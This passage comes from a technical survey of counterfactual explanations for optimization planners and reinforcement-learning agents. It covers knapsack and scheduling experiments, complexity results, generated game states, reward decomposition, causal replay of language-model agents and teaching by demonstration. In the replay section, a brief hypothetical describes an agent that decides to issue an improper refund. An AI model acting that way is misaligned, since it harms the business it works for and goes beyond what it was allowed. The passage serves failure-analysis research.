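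Korikov and Beck tested the method on 180 knapsack problems, which have the same form as the robot's problem. The goal is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each problem had 20 to 40 items, and each question reversed 5 to 15 of the decisions. A mixed-integer programming solver, which works with linear inequalities and whole-number variables, answered all 180 within the five-minute limit. Constraint programming, which searches by ruling out possible values, did less well as the solver for the planning problems, answering 127 when combined with a mixed-integer master problem. That rose to 163 when they let the subproblem stop after one second if it had already found a better plan than the foil's, since any such plan can serve as a rival.

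They also tested 180 problems of scheduling up to 15 jobs on one machine. Each problem came with a question about why certain jobs didn't start at particular times, and only the priorities of those jobs could change. The fastest method overall found an explanation for 84 questions, proved that none existed for 92 and ran out of time on four. Of the 20 problems with 15 jobs and a question about eight of them, 18 had no explanation.

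Every foil in the scheduling tests was a possible schedule, but often no set of priorities would have made it the best one. Korikov and Beck acknowledge that telling users no change would give them what they want isn't particularly helpful. Users do at least learn that changing the priorities of their own jobs won't work. The cause may be other jobs or the earliest times at which jobs can start, and this method can't change either.

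### Choosing which changes to allow

The changes so far have been to the values of jobs. If the battery can change as well, there are more ways to bring B into the plan:

| What may change | Smallest change | Best plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B | 2 points more for a tie, 3 to win outright | B and C, worth 12 or 13 |
| Battery life, up or down | 1 minute less | B and C, worth 10 |
| Battery life, up only | 10 minutes more | A and B, worth 14 |
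| Time that B takes | 10 minutes less | A and B, worth 14 |

With 59 minutes of battery, the robot no longer has time for both A and C, and the best remaining plan is B and C. This is the smallest change to the battery that puts B in the plan, but it is useless because it produces the foil by making the current plan impossible, and nobody who asked for B would shorten the battery life to get it.

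The same thing happens in larger problems. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) give an example of choosing the cheapest set of items with a total weight of at least 2,358. The best choice is three items that together weigh 2,401. For each of the other seven items, they calculated the smallest change in weights that would bring it into every best solution. For four of the seven, that change left the item's own weight as it was and made the three chosen items lighter by 44 in total, leaving them one unit short of the minimum.

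The person producing the explanation should therefore decide, before running the search, which numbers may change, in which direction and by how much. Measuring the distance also requires a common scale, because minutes of battery life can't otherwise be compared with points of value. One option is to scale each change by how difficult it would be to make.

Which inputs should be allowed to change depends on what the explanation is for. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) apply the method to electricity networks in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*. In their example, the cheapest of five generators runs at 233.8 MW although it could produce 500, and a user asks why it isn't producing at least 400. They allow only electricity demand to change, since it is one of the main reasons today's plan differs from yesterday's. The generator would have reached 400 MW if demand at one point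 in the network had been 190 MW instead of 140. The limits of the power lines hold the generator back, and the explanation shows the user where in the network demand matters, which is useful even if nobody tries to raise demand. The explanation also points to a different line from the one that a standard measure of congestion ranks as the most costly.

### A tie or a guarantee

If B's value rises by 2, the plan with B ties with the robot's current plan, and the solver may still return the current one. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of counterfactual in *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*. After a *weak* counterfactual, at least one of the best plans has the property the user asked for, and after a *strong* one, all of them do. With whole-number values, a rise of 2 is the smallest weak counterfactual for B and a rise of 3 is the smallest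 strong one. If fractions are allowed, there is no smallest strong counterfactual, because any rise above 2 is enough, whether 2.1, 2.01 or less. Engelhardt and colleagues use whole numbers partly to avoid this problem.

They illustrate the difference with three items that cost 1, 2 and 2 and weigh 1, 3 and 2. The task is to reach a total weight of at least 3 as cheaply as possible. The best choice is the second item alone, which costs 2. Only the weights of the second and third items can change, and the question is what change to them would make the third item part of the best choice.

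If the third item weighed 3 instead of 2, it would also be sufficient by itself, at the same cost of 2. This change of 1 is a weak counterfactual, because it makes a plan with the third item one of the best. If the second item also weighed 2 instead of 3, it would no longer be sufficient by itself, and the third item alone would be the single best choice. This total change of 2 is a strong counterfactual. No change of 1 would be a strong counterfactual, because it would either leave a tie or keep the third item out.

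The distinction between weak and strong counterfactuals matters when someone acts on the explanation. Kurtz and colleagues describe a supplier who asks how far to cut prices so that a food-aid organisation buys a certain amount of wheat. A supplier who follows a weak counterfactual could cut prices and still not get the order, because the organisation's solver might pick another plan of equal cost. Even if the supplier gets the order, a later change to the solver's settings could reverse it. An explanation meant to guarantee an outcome should therefore be a strong counterfactual.

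Kurtz and colleagues also define a *relative* counterfactual, which requires only a plan that has the desired property and whose value stays within a chosen multiple of the original plan's value. In the robot's case, a user who would accept a plan worth 10 needs no change, since the plan B and C already qualifies. For linear problems without whole-number decisions, and under some conditions on the permitted changes, a relative counterfactual takes about as long to compute as the original plan. But a relative counterfactual doesn't show what would make the planner choose differently, so someone with authority over the plan must be willing to accept one that isn't the best.

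### How long the search takes

The search is simple if only one limit can change. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that we can try its possible values in order of distance from the current one. For each value, the solver finds the best plan overall and the best plan with the foil, and the search stops when the two are equally good. If the robot's battery life can only increase, we try 61 minutes, then 62, and so on up to 70, calling the solver twice each time.

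The general problem is harder than planning itself. The question "Is there a plan worth at least 12 points?" belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is the plan. For the question "Is there a permitted change that would make a plan with B the best?", the evidence would be a change and a plan. To check it, we would have to show that no other plan is better, which is also a hard problem.

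Solving a problem of this form means deciding whether something exists that passes a test against all possible rivals. Such problems make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP by allowing more alternations between "there is" and "for all". Engelhardt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is *complete* for this level, meaning it belongs to the level and is at least as hard as every other problem there. This holds for both weak and strong counterfactuals, even if only one constraint can change and every decision is yes or no. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a weak counterfactual within a fixed factor of the smallest one.

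The proof uses a game in which one player removes up to a certain number of items and the other packs the most valuable knapsack possible from what remains. Deciding whether the first player can keep the knapsack's value below a target was already known to be complete for the second level. Engelhardt and colleagues showed that any such game can be rewritten as a question about counterfactuals, where removing an item becomes making it too heavy to pack.

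This result concerns the worst case, so Engelhardt and colleagues also measured how their algorithms perform in practice. They ran 960 tests on knapsack problems with 10 to 40 items. Each test had one changeable constraint, weights that could change by up to 5% and a ten-hour limit. The algorithms found the smallest change in 668 tests and showed in 250 that no permitted change would work. The other 42 ran out of time, including 32 of the 240 tests with 40 items. The researchers conclude that problems with up to 40 items can be solved within a few hours. That may be acceptable for someone investigating an incident, but not for a user waiting for a robot to answer. Many practical schedules also contain far more than 40 decisions.

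*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) presents a method for larger problems that does not guarantee finding the smallest change. The method relies on the fact that small changes usually don't affect the best plan. If only the robot's battery life changes, for example, the set of possible plans changes only at 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 minutes, when another job or combination of jobs begins to fit. Goerigk and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the smallest change always lies on such a boundary. They build a decision tree that splits the possible parameter values along such boundaries, then search the tree for the nearest region in which the foil's plan is best.

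The method can handle changes to several constraints at once, which the exact algorithms of Engelhardt and colleagues can't do on problems of any useful size. On knapsack problems and problems of where to open facilities, it found good counterfactuals much faster than the available alternatives. An explanation found this way should say that the change would have been enough to change the plan, without claiming that it was the smallest such change.

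### Changes that people can act on

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes the cost of a counterfactual as the effort and resources needed to make the change in the real world. The formulas above measure how much the numbers in a model change, which can be very different. Ten more minutes of battery life and ten fewer minutes for job B both count as a change of ten, but the first might require a new battery, while the second might only require moving a shelf.

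Sometimes the questioner can make the smallest sufficient change. In an example from Engelhardt and colleagues, a city wants to keep traffic out of its centre, and that change is to lower the toll on another road by one unit. A city that sets the tolls can do this. The patient who asks for an earlier appointment cannot choose to have a more urgent condition. But Korikov and colleagues note that the patient could respond to the explanation by getting a second opinion on the urgency score or arguing that the score is an unfair basis for the decision.

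Wachter and colleagues had already warned that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, because some facts are easier to change than others. They recommended giving several different counterfactuals. For the robot, these could be a longer-lasting battery, a quicker way of doing B and a higher value for B, and the user would choose among them. The solver can produce this list by running the search once for each kind of change.

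Counterfactuals also hold everything else constant, but in practice changing one thing may change others. If a longer-lasting battery is heavier and slows the robot down, jobs A and B might together take more than 70 minutes, in which case the advice to fit a 70-minute battery would fail. Wachter and colleagues state that their approach doesn't rely on knowing how one fact causes another, but anyone who offers a counterfactual as advice needs to know this. One safeguard is to put all the consequences of the change into the model, including the slower jobs, and solve it again before giving the advice.

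Counterfactuals can also reveal information about other people. Gupta and colleagues imagine a lecturer who wants to teach on Monday and is told that this would be possible if another course moved to Tuesday. That explanation would help the administrator, who can move the course, but the lecturer can't move it and learns about a colleague's timetable. Korikov and colleagues avoid this by changing only the questioner's own numbers. A customer who asks why two deliveries aren't arriving sooner would learn what priority to pay for on those two orders, and nothing about other people's orders.

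This restriction keeps other people's numbers out of the explanation, but the questioner may still be able to work them out. Suppose jobs A and B belong to different customers, and B's owner learns that B would tie for a place in the plan at 8 points. If B's owner also knows that B would take A's place and that the rest of the plan would stay the same, they can infer that A is worth exactly 8. Where such values are confidential, the operator could round the threshold up and say that 10 points would be enough. This would still be true, but B's owner might pay for more points than necessary.

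## Counterfactuals for agents trained by reinforcement learning

Since a neural policy has no constraints to inspect, an investigator has to experiment on it by changing the state, the action or the whole policy. Changing the state shows what the agent's decision depended on. Changing the action shows what the agent gained or avoided by its decision, and changing the policy shows how the agent compares with another way of doing the task.

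### Finding a nearby state

A *counterfactual state*, as Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) define it in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, differs as little as possible from the real one but leads the agent to pick the foil. Let *s* be the real state, *a*′ the foil, and π(*s*′) the action that the policy picks in a candidate state *s*′. The problem is to find the *s*′ that minimises

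distance(*s*, *s*′) + λ × [π(*s*′) ≠ *a*′],

where the bracket equals 1 if the policy doesn't pick the foil and 0 if it does.

The delivery robot took the long corridor because the door on the short one is open only 40% of the time. Suppose a trained network now makes this choice and the percentage is one of its inputs. With distance in percentage points and λ = 100, some of the candidates are:

| Door open | Distance | Policy picks | Penalty | Total |
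|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (real) | 0 | Long corridor | 100 | 100 |
| 44% | 4 | Long corridor | 100 | 104 |
| 45% | 5 | Short corridor | 0 | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | Short corridor | 0 | 20 |

The answer is 45%. The penalty λ has to be larger than the greatest distance we would accept between the real state and the counterfactual. With λ = 3, the real state itself would have the lowest total, and choosing it would explain nothing.

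This search requires only the policy's outputs. With a single input we can try every value, but a game image has thousands of pixels, so programs usually follow a gradient towards better candidates. This requires a smooth penalty. Olson and colleagues use log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the policy gives to the foil.

When an agent's input is an image, changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice can alter the network's choice. Such an image meets the objective very well but is useless as an explanation, so the search has to be limited to images that look as if they came from the game.

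### Generated images for game agents

Olson and colleagues recorded agents playing Atari games and used the recordings to train a generator, a network that draws a game image from a compressed description of the scene and the agent's probabilities for each action. Training removes information about the agent's choice from the description, so the generator has to get it from the probabilities. To make a counterfactual image, the researchers keep the description and shift the probabilities towards the foil, the alternative action. In one *Space Invaders* example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were removed from the picture.

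In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), an early version of this work, people rated the realism of the generated images at 4.00 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for real game images. The later study asked people who weren't machine-learning experts to tell a normal agent from one that couldn't see its own ship. The two agents had similar game scores, and people couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. Participants did better with the counterfactual images than with either no explanation or the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had taken the foil action. Recorded frames are always real, but even 25 million recorded steps didn't always contain a close match.

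In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) treat generating counterfactuals as translating images from one group to another. They sort recorded states by the action the agent chose in each, then train a network to redraw a "left" state as a "right" state, as other networks redraw horses as zebras. Translating the result back must restore the original image, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only recordings of states and actions, whereas Olson's needs access to the inside of the agent's network.

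Depending on the agent, 46% to 70% of the new images led it to pick the foil, compared with 17% to 28% of the images from Olson's method. So at least three in ten of the new images are false explanations. Anyone who uses such a generator should run the agent on each image and discard those for which it doesn't pick the foil.

For a user study, Huber and colleagues trained three *Pac-Man* agents with different rewards, so that one chased blue ghosts, one ate power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.80 out of three points with no explanation, 1.18 with Olson's images and 1.65 with the newer ones. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who saw the newer images but none of the 30 in the control group. People could be excluded for not looking at the explanations,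 and the control group had none to look at.

Neither kind of image helped people decide which agent to use for surviving longer or scoring more points. Neither made people more satisfied with the explanations, and those who saw Olson's images were less satisfied than those who saw none.

### States that can occur

A realistic image can still show a state the agent could never be in. *RACCER* (2023), by Gajcin and Dusparic, therefore searches only among states the agent can reach in its environment. It replaces the distance between images with three measures: how many actions it takes to reach the new state, how likely the agent's policy is to take that path, and how likely those actions are to lead there given the randomness in the environment. In a user study, people who saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL predicted the agent's behaviour correctly 71% of the time, and people who saw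 those from RACCER did better.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated bike-sharing network. A trained agent moves bikes between five stations, and 38 numbers describe each state. Gajcin and colleagues adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with numbers instead of images and tested three versions of RACCER on 100 decisions. One version searches a tree of possible action sequences. The other two use an evolutionary algorithm to look for a change in the agent's future or recent past.

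| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Plausible | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 14 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER, future | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER, past | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

RACCER was bound to score perfectly for plausibility because it takes its states from the simulator. The generated states failed nearly a fifth of the time, even though the test checked only three simple limits, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. Every method did poorly in the last column. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 numbers, which is a lot to take in as an explanation. The foil was also easy to satisfy, since any different action counted, including moving four bikes instead of five. Gajcin and colleagues did not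 test the explanations on users.

Searching the past is useful for investigating an incident, while someone who wants the agent to behave differently from now on is better served by searching the future. Both can miss the explanation a user needs. For example, the delivery robot's actions don't affect how often the door is open, so a search over them would find the 45% state only if the simulator happened to vary the door.

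### The state that the expected action required

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use its predictions for practice. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a second network on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state. An explanation then takes four steps:

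1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The world model predicts the state to which that action would have led.
3. The reverse model generates an earlier state from which the action would have led there.
4. The user compares the generated state with the real one.

The researchers tested this with an agent that made coffee in a simple two-dimensional world from ingredients such as lava. Before each run they changed something, such as by moving or removing an object, and the agent failed or took a detour. The 33 people in the control group saw a video and four snapshots of the run. The 37 in the treatment group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the state should have been. Participants picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in sixteen.

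People with the generated images found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the control group, in about the same amount of time. They also reported more trust and less mental effort. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% identified with the images and 3% without them.

This is a large effect, but the set-up made the task easy for the method. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The reverse model had seen only that layout, so its images mostly showed where things used to be. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test this. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the policy would choose the expected action in the generated state, so it is worth giving the state to the policy to check.

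### What another action would have led to

Nearby states reveal what a decision depends on, but not what the agent gains from it. To find that out, we can simulate the foil:

1. Return the simulator to the state in which the agent made the decision.
2. Force the foil and let the agent's policy choose every later action.
3. Do the same with the action that the agent actually chose.
4. Compare the two trajectories and the rewards of each type.

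Step 4 uses *reward decomposition*, which splits the Q-value into parts that a user can recognise. If *r*ₜ,ₖ is the reward of type *k* at step *t* and γ is the discount factor, the Q-value is the expected value of

Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ,ₖ.

The delivery robot has two types of reward, the cost of walking and the reward for delivering the parcel:

| Choice | Walking | Delivery | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | −3.44 | 14.58 | 11.14 |
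| Short corridor, door open | −1.90 | 18.00 | 16.10 |
| Short corridor, door locked | −4.69 | 11.81 | 7.12 |
| Short corridor, average | −3.57 | 14.29 | 10.71 |

The long corridor is better by 0.43 on average, with about 0.30 coming from delivering sooner and 0.13 from walking less. A user who doesn't mind a slightly later delivery can now question the part of the reward that depends on delivery time.

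*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a system that shows the two trajectories together. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly explain why the agent chose its action, since users have to infer its preferences from the outcomes, and they suggest showing the decomposed rewards as well. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw decomposed rewards got 60% of the available points on a test much like theirs. Their own participants scored 1.65 out of 3, or 55%, so neither kind of explanation brought people close to a full understanding.

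A rollout can make the foil look worse than it is. The forced action may put the agent in a state that it rarely encountered in training and handles badly. The comparison then correctly shows what this agent would have achieved, but a more experienced agent might have succeeded with the foil.

### Comparing longer stretches of behaviour

Users often have questions about more than one action, such as why the agent isn't more cautious or whether a simple rule would do as well. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn such questions into simulations. In its test case of four connected water tanks, the agent sets the voltage of two pumps every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at their target levels.

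The simplest question fixes an action for a while, such as holding one pump at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. For a word like "cautious", the system alters the agent's sequence of actions with the formula

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + α(*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁),

where *a*ₜ is the original action and *b*ₜ the altered one. A value of α below 1 makes the changes more gradual, and a value above 1 exaggerates them. If the agent raised the voltage from 2 to 6 and kept it there, α = 0.3 would give 3.2, then 4.0, then 4.6. Since the formula only smooths a sequence chosen for the original water levels, it doesn't show how well a controller designed to be cautious would do.

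Users can also propose a different policy. In one example, each pump runs at 8 volts when the error for its tank is negative and at 1 volt otherwise. A language model writes this rule as code, the simulator runs it for 200 seconds, and then the trained agent takes over. Compared with the trained agent, the rule makes the water levels swing more and earns less reward.

With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, the system chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. Kim and colleagues did not test it on users, and in one of their examples the language model's explanation disagrees with the result in the main text. They asked why the agent didn't do the opposite for 200 seconds, to prevent the level in one tank from briefly moving the wrong way. In the main text, they report that this helped that tank at once but harmed another. The language model's sample answer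 in the supplement describes both tanks as destabilised. Users should see the simulated curves as well as the text, because the simulations are reproducible but the wording varies between runs.

### Separating the effect of an action from luck

Rerunning a simulation with a different action also draws new random events, so the difference between two single runs may be mostly luck. If we simulate the short corridor once and the door happens to be open, the return is 16.10 and the robot's choice of the long corridor looks like a mistake, but the door may be locked in the next simulation.

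One remedy is to repeat each rollout many times and compare the averages, which would be 11.14 and 10.71. This is the right comparison for explaining the robot's choice, because the robot didn't know whether the door was open. But we can't use it to work out what would have happened on that particular day.

To answer that question, we need a *structural causal model*, here a description of the environment in which the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise term *u*. All the randomness is in *u*, which for the robot is whether the door was open. We infer *u* from what we know about the day, change the action, and compute the outcome with the same *u*.

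Suppose a draught sensor went off that day, which it does 80% of the time when the door is open and 20% when it is locked. The probability that the door was open rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%,

and the expected return of the short corridor rises to 13.65. The robot would probably have done better by taking it, but the long corridor was still the right choice given what the robot knew. An incident report should keep these two statements apart. If a system skips the step of inferring the noise, its counterfactual is, in the words of *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

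In a simulator, we can read the noise instead of inferring it. Reusing the random seed is often not enough to keep the noise the same. If the new action causes the program to draw one extra random number, every later event receives a different number from before. Storing a separate number for each event, such as the state of each door at each time, is safer.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, tested this approach on a language-model agent that configures a mobile network. An operator asks what would have happened if they had worded their request differently. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to its probabilities. One way is to draw a random number from a certain distribution for every possible token, add it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and choose the token with the highest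 sum. Farzaneh and colleagues store these numbers and reuse them with the new request. They infer the network's noise from the original outcome using a simplified simulator.

The "real" network was itself a detailed simulation, so rerunning it with the same seed gave the true answer. In 100 tests, the simplified simulator's predicted data rates had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for submitting the new request to the real network. The simplified simulator did better because it kept the conditions of the original episode, which a fresh run on the real network did not.

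### Language-model agents

Storing the random numbers requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which users of commercial models usually don't have. Reusing them can also give the wrong answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. We ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the random numbers makes the token "2" more likely again, so a cautious agent appears to become brave.

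Their solution is to carry over the meaning of the action instead of the token:

1. Classify the observed action, here as cautious, and infer the noise that would account for this classification.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely a cautious action is in the new situation.
3. Choose among the new actions according to how well they fit, which here favours the options that avoid the lion.

The method needs only samples of the model's output. In one test, the researchers altered a model that was writing biographies of men so that it wrote about women, and asked how each biography would have continued. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% when they reused the noise for each token. They had told the method to keep the profession, so this shows that it works as designed. Someone still has to decide which features of an action matter, and a different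 choice can give a different counterfactual. The tests used small models that are now several generations old, and the results for agents in games were only illustrations.

Most work in 2026 uses a more direct method: restore a recorded run to a chosen step, change something and let the agent continue. For example, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results and attributes any change in the agent's behavior to that document. This is justified only if the agent would have repeated its original behavior exactly with the document left in, and language models often behave differently when rerun on the same input.

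Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a *placebo*, in which they replay the agent's original action from the same point. The score of a replacement action is

(success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action),

with five continuations of each. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once with the original, the replacement gets credit for 60 percentage points and not 80.

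One study gave 13 language models the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated back office and asked each model for one replacement action per run. Grok 4.7 achieved the largest gain, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. A successful replacement doesn't necessarily correct the original mistake, because a later action can sometimes rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

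To find the step that settled an outcome, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, restarts the agent at different steps and lets it decide again, without suggesting a better decision. For example, an agent might look up an order, decide to give an improper refund and then issue it. Restarting at the decision may prevent the refund. Restarting at the lookup may prevent it too, because the agent then has to decide again, so the harmless lookup also appears responsible. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a restart still makes a measurable difference, which here is the decision. So far, the evidence that this works comes from small artificial models in which Shah had planted the cause.

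All of these methods assume that the restored run matches the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this by executing the recorded code again, unchanged, for 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and test results, but 68 did when Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of the mismatches were in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens, and did not affect the database, but a live agent reads that text and might respond to it differently.

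Two runs that match on all these checks can still diverge later. In one case, two restored copies had identical databases, and the same password reset request produced the same reply in both but stored different data in each. Before changing anything, an investigator should therefore replay the original run and let it continue past the point of interest. This is practical only with simulated tools, because with real ones every replay would send the agent's emails and issue its refunds again.

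## Choosing demonstrations from a model of what the observer believes

The methods so far explain decisions that an agent has already made. People who work beside an agent also need to predict what it will do next, often in situations they have never seen it handle. Most of an agent's behaviour is routine, so watching it for a while reveals little about the choices that are hard to predict. A program can pick a few situations in which the agent's behaviour reveals its goals, and show people those.

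Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) point out in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a list of goals expressed as numerical rewards, especially when there are many rewards or they concern something vague, such as how aggressively a car drives. They assume that people learn from demonstrations through something like *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the reverse of reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values by looking for rewards that would make its behaviour the best choice.

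### What a demonstration reveals

Lee and colleagues write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of *features*, which describe what happens during the step:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *w* · φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′).

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action and *s*′ the next state. The list φ contains the features, *w* contains a weight for each, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. In the paper's example, a robot delivers packages across a grid with patches of mud. The features are crossing mud (weight −3), recharging the battery (3.5) and taking a step (−1). The observer knows the map, the features and what each action does, and has to work out only the weights.

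If the robot always picks the best action, then for every action *a* it takes in a state *s*, and every alternative *b*,

*w* · (μ(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0.

The list μ(*s*, *a*) gives the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes *a* in *s* and then follows its policy. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the Q-value of *a*, so the inequality means that the chosen action's Q-value is at least as high as the alternative's.

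Suppose the direct route crosses one patch of mud, and the robot goes round it, which takes two extra steps. Ignoring discounting, the detour has one patch of mud less than the direct route and two steps more. With *w*ₘ as the weight for mud and *w*ₛ as the weight for a step, this gives

−*w*ₘ + 2*w*ₛ ≥ 0.

If the penalty for a step is 1, then *w*ₛ is −1 and *w*ₘ can be at most −2. The observer can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps.

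In another layout, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot drives through one patch. The direct route now has one patch of mud more than the detour and four steps fewer, so

*w*ₘ − 4*w*ₛ ≥ 0,

and mud costs at most as much as four steps. Neither demonstration reveals anything about recharging.

Doubling all the weights would change none of these inequalities, so behaviour can reveal only the ratios between the weights. Lee and colleagues therefore scale every set of weights to a length of 1. With three features, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and each inequality cuts part of it away. The area that remains measures how much the observer still doesn't know. If we leave out recharging, the sphere becomes a circle and the area becomes an angle. An observer who knows only that each step lowers the reward starts with half the circle, or 180°. The first demonstration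 leaves 26.6° and the second leaves 12.5°.

### Picking the most informative demonstration

In *machine teaching*, a teacher who knows how a learner learns chooses examples for it. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the fewest demonstrations that specify the reward as precisely as behaviour can. They showed that this reduces to *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Fast approximate methods exist for set cover.

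This approach assumes the learner uses standard IRL, which generates alternatives by changing one action and then following the robot's own policy. In the second layout, a robot that stepped aside from the mud and then followed its policy might turn back and drive through it. Someone watching would be more likely to wonder why the robot didn't go all the way round. Standard IRL can therefore underrate a demonstration by missing the alternative the person has in mind, or overrate one by including alternatives the person would never consider.

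Lee and colleagues instead generate the alternatives from what the observer might believe:

1. Sample several sets of weights from the region that the observer's beliefs could still occupy.
2. For each sample, compute the route that someone with those beliefs would expect in each possible layout.
3. Compare the expected routes with the robot's actual route, and turn each difference into an inequality.
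4. Show the demonstration that shrinks the region by the largest factor.
5. Update the region and repeat until no demonstration would shrink it further.

Suppose the observer has seen the first demonstration and knows that mud costs at least two steps. The program samples three beliefs, in which mud costs 2.5, 5 and 10 steps, and considers three layouts with one patch of mud on the direct route:

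| Extra steps to avoid the mud | Robot's route | Expected if mud costs 2.5 | Expected if 5 | Expected if 10 | What it reveals | Angle left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Round | Round | Round | Round | Nothing new | 26.6° |
| 4 | Through | Through | Round | Round | Mud costs at most 4 | 12.5° |
| 6 | Through | Through | Through | Round | Mud costs at most 6 | 17.1° |

The program picks the layout with the four-step detour. When the robot drives through, an observer who expected it to go round has to give up every belief under which going round would have been best, while one who already expected this learns little.

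The robot takes its best route in every demonstration, and the program chooses only the layout. Human teachers often exaggerate instead. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an experiment in which one group of people steered through a grid just to do the task, and a second group also tried to show an observer what the rewards were. Programs that learned from the second group estimated the rewards better. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a demonstrator can do better by giving up some reward to convey more information. Exaggeration is risky for a robot, though, because it works only if observers know that the robot is teaching them. If the robot made a six-step detour to emphasise that it dislikes mud, an observer who took this for normal behaviour would conclude that the robot considers mud at least as bad as six extra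 steps.

### Whether people predict better

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and excluded four who did far worse than the rest, leaving 212. Each participant learned three grid tasks: the delivery task, one with two kinds of tile that carried a penalty, and one with a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each step. Participants knew the features but not the weights, and saw coloured shapes in place of mud and skateboards so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. After five to seven demonstrations of a task, they predicted the robot's route in six new layouts.

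The researchers chose these layouts using a measure of difficulty based on the same model. A test is hard if few of the beliefs an observer might still hold would lead to the correct prediction. Participants predicted the route correctly in 40% of the hard tests, 71% of the medium ones and 86% of the easy ones, and were less confident on harder tests. The measure is useful with any teaching method, because a supervisor who gets only easy tests right may still misjudge the robot in unusual situations.

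Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen with the model of their beliefs, and the other half saw demonstrations chosen with the group's earlier method, which used standard IRL:

| Tests | Earlier method | Model of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 37% correct | 44% correct |
| Easy | 90% correct | 83% correct |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the one on hard tests only barely (*p* = 0.048). There was no significant effect overall, and the new method required more mental effort.

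The loss on easy tests came from participants who were not introduced to the features gradually. Half of each group saw demonstrations that built up gradually, for example by covering mud and steps before recharging. People taught this way with the model of beliefs got 91% of the easy tests right, about the same as those taught with the earlier method, compared with 75% for those taught with the model of beliefs but without the gradual introduction. The most surprising demonstrations may be too difficult for someone who hasn't grasped the basics. The comparison isn't quite clean, because keeping the number of demonstrations equal across groups meant that the group without the gradual introduction saw slightly less informative ones in two of the tasks.

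### Checking what the observer has learned

The 2022 algorithm assumes that people draw every conclusion a demonstration allows. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) drop this assumption and test the learner during teaching. They use a *particle filter* to track what the learner might believe. Each particle is a possible set of reward weights, with a probability that the learner believes it.

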